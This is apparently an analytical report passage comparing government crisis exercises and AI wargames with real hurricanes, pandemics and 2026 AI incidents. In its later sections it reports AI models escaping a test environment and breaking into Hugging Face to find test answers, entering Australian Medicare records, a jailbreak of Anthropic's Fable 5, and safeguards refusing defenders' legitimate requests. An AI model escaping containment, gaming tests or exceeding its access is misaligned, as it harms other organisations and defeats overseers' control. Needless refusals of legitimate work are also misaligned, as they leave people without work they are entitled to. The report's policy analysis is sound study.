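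AI can also add to what human players know. In Snow Globe's first full game, six people worked with AI assistants, and three-quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Such suggestions could partly make up for a small group of players not knowing about a relevant law. However, the survey probably had only four replies, since six can't produce the reported average rating of 4.25 out of five and the reported shares fit four. Everyone who answered thought the assistant seemed accurate, but nobody reports checking whether its suggestions were lawful or workable.

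### AI systems as referees

An AI referee rules on orders instead of giving them, so it affects a government's capacity more directly than an AI player does. Brennan and colleagues consider a language model's tendency to invent plausible detail an advantage here, because a referee has to describe events that nobody planned. That is true for a fictional country, but in an exercise about the United States, an invented agency or emergency power is a mistake that players may not recognise.

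Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* gives a player's account of such rulings. The game, The Great Panic, is about a zombie outbreak in 2030. The player, who had already played it with a human referee, took the American side. In the first turn the US government announced a $3 trillion stimulus on condition that states accept federal authority, including martial law. It also asked the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to form a joint taskforce.

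The AI then produced 14 headlines dated a week later. One reported that the stimulus "faces turbulence", but none of the 14 mentioned Congress, which would have to approve the money. Another reported that the United States and the Southeast Asian countries had become partners, though their association works by consensus and rarely moves that fast. In the next turn the player ordered the arrest of uncooperative governors, and the headlines a month later described a "federal clampdown". Some of these may be reasonable guesses about a country in panic, but together they give the president a great deal of power.

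One session can't show whether an AI referee is more generous than a human one, but an organiser can find out with little effort by testing the referee before anyone plays. The organiser submits the same order 40 times with a friendly Congress and 40 times with a hostile one, and compares how often it succeeds. If the rate hardly changes, the referee isn't taking Congress into account. The same test works for a missing statute, an understaffed agency or a company that sues. Human facilitators could rule on the same written orders, and a panel of former officials could provide a standard for both. A referee that failed would still be useful if its errors were consistent, because the organiser could correct them in the instructions.

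### Which way the usual choices err

Until somebody runs such comparisons, readers can only infer the direction of each setting's error from the rules, the law and past cases. The size of the error is unknown for all six settings.

| Setting | Usual choice | Direction of error | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roles | One or two people speak for the government, or a council without Congress, courts or states | Overstates unity and speed; understates what agencies and states know and can contribute | Moderate: games with governors produced litigation, but nobody has run the same crisis with and without them |
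| Resources | Two actions a turn with no upkeep, or no limit at all | The action limit understates how much a state does at once; free upkeep and unlimited recommendations overstate what it can sustain | Moderate: the direction follows from the rules and from how governments fund their agencies |
| Powers | Players or staff papers propose orders, and legal objections depend on somebody raising them | Overstates the power to halt training or take over a company; understates little-known powers, such as demanding information | Strong on what the statutes contain, weak on how courts would apply them to AI |
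| Information | One accurate briefing about the crisis, and little private contact with companies | Overstates knowledge of the crisis; understates knowledge of domestic companies where the state has testers | Moderate: public attribution of past attacks took weeks or months, but what governments know in private is often secret |
| Time | Two-year turns with accelerated AI, or sessions that cover weeks or months | Understates emergency orders in long turns and legislation in short sessions | Strong for ordinary laws, weak for how fast a legislature would move in an AI crisis |
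| Chance that an order works | The facilitator decides, sometimes without any check | Overstates when there is no check; could go either way when the facilitator sets odds | Weak: no government has yet tried most of these orders |

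## Comparing earlier government exercises with the events that followed

Emergency planners can sometimes compare an exercise with the real crisis that followed it. A hurricane exercise in Louisiana and two influenza exercises, one British and one American, took place between five months and just over three years before real disasters. Official investigators later published much of what the governments did, so readers can see which of the designers' assumptions held.

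### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies and 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) spent eight days in Baton Rouge planning for a hurricane hitting New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) paid for the exercise, and the state helped design it. In the scenario, a slow Category 3 storm named Pam brings 20 inches of rain and pushes water over the levees that protect the low-lying city. The organisers had only 53 days to prepare, so they used the exercise to write a plan instead of testing an existing one, as is usual.

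In *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (2006), a published hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Wayne Fairley of FEMA said that the participants assigned duties under existing law and did not try to change anyone's authority. They did assume that the law would work quickly. The hazardous materials section of IEM's *Southeast Louisiana Catastrophic Hurricane Functional Plan* (2004), a draft the contractor compiled from their notes, starts with state and presidential disaster declarations already approved and some supplies already in place. The assumption about declarations was sound, as President Bush declared an emergency in Louisiana two days before Hurricane Katrina arrived on 29 August 2005, and a major disaster the day it arrived.

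The participants who planned how to drain New Orleans assumed that the levees would hold. They regarded this as the worst case because the city lies in a bowl, where intact levees would trap the floodwater. Their plan called for engineers to cut through some of the levees to let the water out. In Katrina the levees broke, and water from the lake kept pouring in after the storm had passed.

The contractor's forecasts of physical damage were otherwise good. At the same hearing, its chief executive, Madhu Beriwal (2006), compared them with what people knew about Katrina by January 2006.

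| | Pam's projection | Katrina, provisional count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in Louisiana without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| People in public shelters before landfall | 55,000 | About 60,000 |
| Hospitals affected | 15% of those in 13 parishes | All those in New Orleans |
| People who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | 61,290 | About 1,100, with more than 3,000 people missing |

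Beriwal gave most of the credit for the high evacuation rate to weather forecasters and the media, and some to officials who remembered Pam's death toll. But evacuation explains only part of the gap in deaths. In Pam's figures, about 1.2 million of the region's 1.9 million residents and tourists stay, and 5% of them die. If 10–20% had stayed and died at the same rate, roughly 10,000 to 19,000 people would have died. Later counts of deaths from Katrina, including those outside the region, stayed below 2,000. Katrina moved faster than Pam and passed east of the city, and Pam's death rate may have been too high.

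The exercise also understated some of what governments could do. A January 2004 planning paper had warned that draining New Orleans could take up to a year, but the Army Corps of Engineers finished in about six weeks. Pam's planners expected about 1,000 helicopter and 20,000 boat rescue missions, while Beriwal's table lists 33,500 missions for the Coast Guard alone.

The worst failure in the response to Hurricane Katrina was a lack of transport for evacuation, which officials knew about beforehand. The organisers of the Hurricane Pam exercise had left out pre-storm evacuation to save money, and FEMA witnesses said other studies had already covered it. At a follow-up session in late July 2005, the head of New Orleans' emergency office said the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before landfall, while a FEMA official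 thought they would need 5,000 buses a day. Katrina struck a month later. The Senate committee concluded in *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of its report on the disaster, that no level of government had arranged the buses and drivers. Rescue crews used the exercise's method of leaving people on the nearest dry ground for others to collect, but many waited there for days without food or water.

FEMA had also postponed a session in September 2004 because it could not find $15,000 for travel. Planners left topics including security, communications and command for later workshops, which never took place. When Katrina cut off Plaquemines Parish, the state sent the parish's emergency director satellite phones that did not work.

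Officials disagreed afterwards about what the exercise had committed them to. The U.S. House of Representatives' *A Failure of Initiative* reports that the emergency director of Jefferson Parish had expected FEMA's help after 48 to 72 hours, and that he said substantial relief took 11 days. Some state and parish officials regarded Pam as a contract. Beriwal described the plan as a guide that state and local officials had to turn into detailed plans, and a FEMA officer said that Louisiana had made progress on only one of the six areas it was supposed to develop. All of them had reasons to blame someone else, but one of Pam's designers told Senate investigators that the FEMA director, the governor and the mayor could have reached binding agreements if they had attended. Similarly, nobody plays the president in RAND's AI exercises.

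### Two influenza exercises and COVID-19

More than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016, including ministers, health officials, local emergency planners and staff of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. In the scenario, an influenza pandemic was in its seventh week and could kill 200,000 to 400,000 people in the UK. According to a minister's parliamentary statement republished on the website Parallel Parliament (2020), the designers did not set out to identify what could prevent widespread transmission, so the government's task was to cope with it.

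Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) concluded that the UK's command structures were a sound basis for the response, but that its plans, policies and capability were insufficient for a severe pandemic. Local responders in the exercise doubted that the social care system could look after the patients whom hospitals planned to discharge early to free beds. Between mid-March and mid-April 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people into care homes, many without a COVID-19 test.

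The minister told Parliament in October 2020 that the government had accepted all 22 of the exercise's recommendations and acted on each, but according to BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*, it had completed only eight by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the EU without a deal had taken staff away from the work, which The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* describes as already two years behind schedule in 2019. Peters's *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector* reports that the inquiry also heard that Whitehall had kept the lessons secret from councils, which run social care.

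One recommendation clearly helped. Officials had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which they adapted into the Coronavirus Act in March 2020, and Parliament passed the Act in less than a week.

The most favourable finding has not held up well. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) criticised a preparedness system so complicated that responsibilities were hard to trace, and a strategy aimed at managing the effects of a pandemic rather than stopping its spread. A three-day exercise may show that officials can run meetings and pass messages, but it is a poor test of whether anyone will finish the preparations between crises.

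Crimson Contagion, the American exercise, was led by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It consisted of four events between January and August 2019 and ended with a four-day functional exercise involving local, state and federal bodies, companies and charities. The City of Chicago (2019), which took part, lists the disease as H7N9, a bird flu that had become able to spread easily between people. Political Wire's *Government Exercise Warned of Pandemic Last Year* (2020) quotes a New York Times report that, in the scenario, the first American case appeared in Chicago and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic 47 days later. By then planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. In 2020 the declaration came 50 days after the first confirmed American case.

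HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings* (2020) found that the federal government had too little money set aside for a severe influenza pandemic and that existing plans did not show how it should organise itself when HHS was in charge. Both problems appeared almost immediately in the coronavirus response. The health secretary took charge of the coronavirus task force in January 2020, the vice-president replaced him in late February, and FEMA took over the operational response in March. Congress, which federal exercises typically leave out, addressed the funding shortage much faster, approving $8.3 billion within about six weeks of the first case.

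The players also had information that real officials lacked. IEM, the firm that had planned Pam, produced synthetic case data for them to analyse, according to its *Pandemic Data for HHS's Crimson Contagion Exercise*. In February 2020 the test kits that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent to state laboratories were faulty, and for weeks the government had no reliable estimate of how many Americans had the disease. An influenza scenario makes this failure easy to overlook, since laboratories already test for flu every winter. Planning for influenza left a similar gap in Britain's stockpile of protective equipment, which contained no gowns.

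### Measures that went beyond the exercises

On 23 March 2020 the British prime minister told people to stay at home. The regulations that followed in England relied on a 1984 public health act, which Parliament had amended in 2008. The government therefore already had this power during Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but the exercise was not about stopping transmission. Willingness to use the power grew after China closed off Wuhan in January 2020 and Italy locked down in March. A designer who had asked British officials in 2016 whether they could confine the population might well have heard that it was impossible, when the officials meant that no minister would be willing to order it.

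Crimson Contagion covered measures such as closing schools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governors made most of the decisions about such measures, and about 40 of them had ordered residents to stay at home by early April 2020.

Governments also paid people to stay at home. Britain announced on 20 March 2020 that it would cover 80% of the wages of employees whom companies would otherwise lay off, up to £2,500 a month, and employers could claim a month later. The tax authority could act this quickly because employers already sent it payroll records. The government achieved less with its money where it had no existing system to use. It budgeted up to £37 billion over two years for testing and contact tracing in England, and a parliamentary committee concluded in 2021 that the programme had not achieved its main objective.

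Covid-19 vaccines arrived later than flu planners could have expected, but sooner than any earlier new vaccine. Companies update influenza vaccines every year, so planners could expect a vaccine against a new flu strain within about six months. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, and the previous record for any new vaccine was about four years, for mumps. Governments ordered doses before trials had finished. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of one vaccine, and Britain began vaccinating in December 2020. Governments took on much of the commercial risk, but years of earlier research and an unusually suitable target on the virus also helped.

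Governments still acted faster on some decisions than others, and a government can do more than its planners thought possible but do it too late. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* gives a modelling estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

### The Global Health Security Index

Researchers can also use an index to test claims about capacity, including in countries whose exercises nobody wrote about. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was about 40. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9.

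*Explaining covid-19 performance*, published in the *BMJ*, reported that both then did very badly. Think Global Health pointed out that Vietnam, ranked 50th, was one of the more successful countries at containing the virus early on. Several early studies found that countries with higher scores had more recorded deaths per person.

Part of that result comes from how countries count deaths and how old their people are. For example, suppose the virus infects half the population in each of two countries and kills 5% of infected elderly people and nobody else. In the first country, 20% of people are elderly and officials record every death, so the recorded toll is 500 deaths per 100,000 people. In the second, 5% are elderly and officials record a third of the deaths, so the recorded toll is about 42 per 100,000. The first country looks 12 times worse even though both responded equally well. Ledesma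 and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age and unrecorded deaths, and found that countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality.

This makes the index defensible as a rough guide to countries in general, but it does not explain the case of the United States. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023) argue in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* that the indices do not measure political leadership and public trust, without which a country may not use the capacity it has. They would still use the indices to find gaps, since a laboratory network is necessary even if it is not enough. The producers of the GHS Index make a similar defence on their website, where they write that the pandemic exposed many of the gaps identified in 2019. That defence is hard to refute, because the index had found no country adequately prepared and so had identified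 gaps everywhere.

The scores in a game like Intelligence Rising measure something close to what the index measured. If those scores alone decided what happens, the game would have predicted that the United States would handle the pandemic well.

### The cases people remember

Pam, Cygnus and Crimson Contagion are famous because the real responses went badly. Journalists looked for earlier warnings, and inquiries obtained documents that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. This makes exercises seem better at predicting failure than they are. Suppose 100 exercises each report a serious gap, ten of the imagined crises happen, and the gap proves disastrous in five. People will remember those five and conclude that exercises reliably predict failure, although in the other five crises the warning was wrong or officials had acted on it in time.

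Long lists of recommendations add to the effect, because any real crisis will match some of Cygnus's 22. Exercises on more relevant questions can also go unnoticed. In February 2016 British officials held Exercise Alice, on an outbreak of the coronavirus that causes MERS, and asked for a comparison of quarantine and self-isolation. Alice was much smaller than Cygnus, and few people outside government had heard of it in 2020.

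Exercises that were followed by successful responses get less attention. Reuters reported in March 2020 that South Korean disease experts had held a tabletop exercise the previous December about a family who fell ill with an unknown pneumonia after visiting China, and that the work helped them develop tests quickly. The country recorded fewer than 1,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Boston's emergency services had rehearsed mass-casualty attacks before the marathon bombing of April 2013, and every injured person who reached a hospital alive survived. Neither case proves that the exercises were responsible for the outcome, since South Korea had also learned from a MERS outbreak in 2015 and Boston has several major trauma centres close together. But someone who studied only Katrina and COVID-19 would underestimate how often preparation works.

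### What carries over to AI exercises

Three kinds of error recur in these cases, and an AI designer can do something about each.

| Error | Earlier cases | A change to an AI exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants found a gap and nobody closed it | Buses in Louisiana, social care in England | Give each recommendation an owner and a date, and check a year later |
| The exercise took a missing capacity for granted | Communications in Pam, case data in Crimson Contagion | Remove one routine service, such as secure phones or incident reports, during play |
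| The exercise left out something governments could do | Lockdowns, wage support, early vaccine orders | Ask players for one lawful measure that they consider politically impossible |

The UK Covid Inquiry has recommended that each government publish its findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. RAND's lists of missing playbooks would be more useful with a similar follow-up, provided that an agency, rather than RAND, agreed to write the playbooks.

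The comparison with hurricanes and pandemics is limited because governments have much less institutional experience with AI emergencies. FEMA dates from 1979, and the main American disaster law from 1988. Public health agencies have investigated outbreaks for generations, and courts have ruled on quarantines since the nineteenth century. No government has a comparable record of shutting down AI systems, so a designer cannot assume that a government will have staff who know how to carry out an emergency order. Scenario writers also lack models comparable to the storm-surge models behind Pam's forecasts, so they could easily overestimate how fast rogue agents spread, as Pam's planners may have overestimated deaths.

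Other differences make the task easier. A lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people, while an order to halt frontier training would go to a handful of companies, whose large data centres are hard to hide. But those companies can sue, lobby or move work abroad, and some may know more about the danger than the officials giving the order.

The speed of lawmaking in 2020 may not carry over to an AI crisis either. Congress and Parliament moved quickly when hospitals were filling and other countries had already acted, so an exercise designer who lets a government pass a law within a week should give players an equally visible emergency.

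## Comparing the exercises with how governments acted on AI in 2025 and 2026

Real emergencies followed the hurricane and influenza exercises, so investigators could compare the exercises with the emergencies. No AI disaster of that size has happened, but in 2026 governments had to deal with several incidents involving particular AI models and companies.

| Case | How the government found out | Power it used | Speed | Did the company comply? |
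| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon and other companies phoned officials | Export controls | About a day from the first call to the shutdown | Yes, within five hours, while objecting in public |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI showed officials the model | None, only a request | Before general release | Yes |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, July | The companies told the authorities | No order became public that month | Hugging Face stopped the attack itself | There was no order to obey |
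| Entry into Australian Medicare records by OpenAI's models | OpenAI told officials | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI disclosed it |
| White House accord with six companies, September to December | No single event | None, the accord is voluntary | First deadlines three months after signing | Too early to say in early December |

### How the Fable 5 order came about

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, who used it to find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and nobody objected.

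Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned on a call with White House officials about something else that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

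Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to cooperate and that the administration acted reluctantly. The two sides agree that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., the time given in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and that both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

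Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited the emerging technologies section of the 2018 export control act and a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The order also contradicted the department's published advice that using software remotely is not an export. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

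Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. On 26 June the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

### What the governments knew

Players in RAND's exercises start with an expert briefing whose facts are generally true. In June the warning reached a cabinet member within two days of the launch, faster than most facilitators would assume, but officials and Anthropic disagreed about what it meant. Officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including one from China, could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read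 Amazon's report and thought the government had overreacted.

Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, showed Moussouris the report. But the company also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the government had people who could judge the warning, though their findings became public only when the controls ended. Earlier exercises led players to ask for government testers. This case suggests that designers should also decide whether ministers will wait for the testers' results. In the first turn, a facilitator could deliver a phone tip from a caller with a stake in the outcome, and in the second, the test results.

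The authorities learned of the July attack in a different way. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and other models with their usual safeguards switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that linked their test environment to the internet, escaped, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI contacted it.

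Hugging Face announced the breach on Thursday 16 July and blamed an AI agent from outside the company. The following Tuesday, OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI had been in contact with the US government since it learned of the breach, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The FBI declined to comment (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*).

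The public therefore learned who was responsible five days after it learned of the attack. In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, players find out after a week that AI agents carried out the attack. That seemed short compared with the weeks or months governments took to blame North Korea or Russia for past cyberattacks, but it is about right when, as here, the developer has records of what its models did and is willing to admit it. If the attack came from a stolen copy of a model, nobody would come forward, and a company that feared prosecution might stay quiet. A designer could have one participant play the lawyer of the company whose agents are loose. The lawyer would know the truth from the start and have to decide when to call the government.

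A government may also never find out about an AI incident. The Western Journal's *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* reports, citing The Atlantic, that OpenAI's models accessed records in Australia's Medicare database and tried to enter the databases of at least three other government agencies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably not have known if the company hadn't told them. This is weak evidence, because the Western Journal is a partisan American outlet and its account is second-hand. Kwon also had a reason to stress his company's candour.

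If he is right, an exercise that opens with a briefing on a quiet intrusion gives the cabinet information that a real cabinet might never get. It is much safer to assume that a government would know about an attack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, because it wouldn't need an informant to find out.

### Whether the order worked

The three ways of ruling on a halt order, described earlier, gave it a 100%, 58% or 30% chance of working. A designer who thought all three equally plausible before June should now give them weights of about 53%, 31% and 16%, because a single success is more likely under the generous ruling than under the strict one. One case is not enough to settle which ruling is right.

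There are also reasons to shift less than that. Lutnick's order concerned a product already on sale, and anyone with an account could see whether Anthropic had withdrawn it. A training run inside a private data centre is much harder to check from outside. Governments also tend to give orders they expect companies to obey, whereas players in an exercise often propose orders no official would risk. Companies will therefore have obeyed real orders more often than they would obey the ones players invent.

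Lutnick's order restricted foreign nationals, but Anthropic complied with a worldwide shutdown that also cut off Americans. As a condition for lifting the controls, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Many security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model. The government settled for a new filter, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. A facilitator who divides an order into steps should add one for whether the company can do what the order requires.

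The shutdown had other harmful effects that a two-turn exercise would probably leave out. Foreign staff at Anthropic lost access to their own company's best models. Some of the organisations that operate and defend critical American infrastructure went two weeks without Mythos 5, which they used against the same attacks that worried officials. By the following Tuesday, talks between Anthropic and the administration had reached an impasse. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, the second meeting takes place a week after the first, so a second briefing based on this case could report all these effects to the players who had caused them.

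Exercise designers could also borrow a complication from July. When Hugging Face asked leading American models to help reconstruct the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Its staff instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines to go through more than 17,000 records. Players in Robot Insurgency wanted experts who could analyse an AI system quickly, but nobody had told them that safeguards might also block the experts' requests.

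Weak legal authority mattered less in June than a strict facilitator would expect. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it went beyond what the law allows. The department lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, whereas the steel companies needed about two months to defeat President Truman in 1952. A facilitator who rules that an order fails because it is unlawful therefore understates what a president can do in the short term. A better ruling would let the order take effect and have a court decide on it in a later turn. The June order does not show that the department has the authority, however, and the pending bill on remote access suggests that its supporters doubt it does.

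### How fast and how often the government acted

The American government took about a day, from the first phone call to the shutdown, to agree on a course of action, choose a legal basis and enforce it. The 18 days of controls would fit into a single turn of the AI Futures Project's exercise and fill about a fortieth of one in Intelligence Rising. A game whose facilitator says that nothing can happen before the next turn would leave out the whole episode.

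The speed is less surprising given what came before. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would receive access to an earlier Mythos model. After officials approved it, Anthropic told them it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan recount a Washington Post report that the additions damaged trust and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So some officials already knew which measure they wanted when Amazon called. Players who first meet a crisis at the table don't have this head start, but an organiser could provide one by giving the player acting as commerce secretary a draft order prepared for another purpose.

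The number of people involved was also closer to that of a small game than one might expect. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI Model* names seven officials, from the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the national cyber director's office and the White House staff, though others may have taken part. A group of that size can agree in a day, and a game with a president and two or three colleagues may reasonably represent an order to a single company, but it would be a poor model of a measure that several departments must carry out.

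The same period shows how restrictive Intelligence Rising's limit of two policy actions is. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to work with the government on new models. The order to Anthropic came ten days later. Under the game's rule, the American team would then have had no actions left until 2028. The real administration later asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 and lifted the controls on Anthropic in two stages. On 29 September it signed an accord with six companies. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), and the Justice Department followed with a task force on 5 November.

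Even if the whole Anthropic affair counts as one action, there were six in about five months. Several were announcements that took little effort, and the game was never meant to record every announcement. But a player would need three turns, or six years of game time, to take six actions, which matters when a report blames a game's government for being slow.

The lag built into Intelligence Rising fits the July attack much better. People familiar with the matter told Business Standard that the models did in hours what would take a skilled hacker a couple of weeks. Help Net Security describes an intrusion of about four days, with one day of intense activity, so the two reports may differ in what they count. On either timeline, no official could have stopped the attack once it was under way. The government could only have required better isolation of such tests beforehand.

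The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (not the American research organisation), reports on a White House meeting on 3 December. The companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. One aim is to stop models entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened to Hugging Face in July, about five months before the first deadline.

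### How far the government could push a large company

Intelligence Rising's facilitators suspect that by the later turns of the game, companies have become too strong for the American government to coerce. Anthropic was about as strong as a company in the game could be. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, it had filed to list its shares, and many security experts took its side. It still gave way in under five hours, after Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The facilitators therefore seem too pessimistic about what the state can do, at least where a company runs its product on computers it controls or rents.

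The order also affected OpenAI, which had not received one. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had shared with the government, and described this as a short-term step. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had asked for the limited release. Two weeks earlier, a person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it amounted to a licensing system and that companies would not cross the White House. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, but a request is surely more persuasive when a competitor has just lost its best product for refusing one. Few exercises reward this kind of deterrence. A facilitator could represent this effect by making other companies more likely to comply with informal requests in the turn or two after a successful order.

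An earlier dispute, over the Pentagon's use of Anthropic's models, ended differently. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use, and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When they couldn't agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. According to Herrera and Nolan, no American company had received that label before. Anthropic kept its terms and challenged the label in court.

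The government could therefore stop Anthropic from selling something but could not make it sell on the government's terms. Anthropic lost some customers by refusing the contract, whereas ignoring the export order would have exposed it to prosecution. Exercises often hide this difference by using a single score for a state's power over a company. The difference matters most for orders that need a company's engineers to build, fix or explain a system, because those orders fail if the engineers do only the minimum.

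The June order also ended in cooperation similar to the usual result in Intelligence Rising, where American governments more often become partners of companies than owners. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a common industry standard. It said some of this would continue existing work, and it remains responsible for keeping most of these promises.

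### Where willingness mattered more

The American government's powers changed little between January 2025 and June 2026, but its use of them changed a great deal. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put export controls on the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, but in June 2026 it claimed a wider power, over the models themselves and over remote access to them. An exercise set in 2025 would have been accurate if its American player left models uncontrolled, but readers would have been wrong to conclude that the government couldn't control them.

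The contrast between June and July is harder to interpret. In June the government had both models offline within a day, although nobody had shown that the Fable jailbreak led to any harm. OpenAI's models broke into another company, yet no comparable order against OpenAI became public in July. One explanation is hostility to Anthropic, which Sacks had accused of stoking fear to obtain favourable regulation. Sacks denied that the June order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. Another explanation is that OpenAI reported the incident and was already investigating it with Hugging Face, while officials thought Anthropic was not taking their warning seriously. Export controls were also a poorer fit in July, because the models had escaped from an internal test and some of them were not on sale.

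All three may have played a part. The useful point for designers is that a government can treat two companies very differently under the same law. Players in RAND's exercises often discuss "the company" without knowing whether the president likes its chief executive. One line about this on the briefing sheet might change the group's recommendation.

The September accord also reflects a choice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary partly because no federal statute plainly lets the president require outside audits. But the administration could have asked Congress for such a statute, or demanded reports under the Defense Production Act as President Biden did. In June, Lutnick was ready to use an authority his department had never claimed before.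 *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (Axios, 2026) describes the result of these shifts as an ad hoc regulatory environment.

The European Commission, by contrast, has statutory powers over general-purpose models. It gained the power to enforce the rules for those models on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law. A European player should therefore start with clearer authority than an American one had in June, but take much longer to gain any authority that the law lacks.

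### What AI companies' own exercises assume about Washington

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have begun to hold planning exercises about a public and political revolt after an AI disaster. Axios reported this on 9 October 2026, in an article republished as Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026). The executives think the most likely cause of such a disaster is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios but said that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

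The planners assume that Democrats, having gained in the November elections, will move fast to shut AI down, and they expect an ageing Congress to struggle to understand the issue. They think the economy depends so heavily on building data centres that slowing down could seriously damage it. They also point out that no order could recall the many open-weight models that anyone can already download.

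The election forecast has held up, since in November Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) referred to newly elected Democratic majorities. The point about open weights matches RAND Europe's exercises, where cabinets lost their leverage once an open-weight model appeared. This point is also the strongest of the four because it doesn't depend on who governs.

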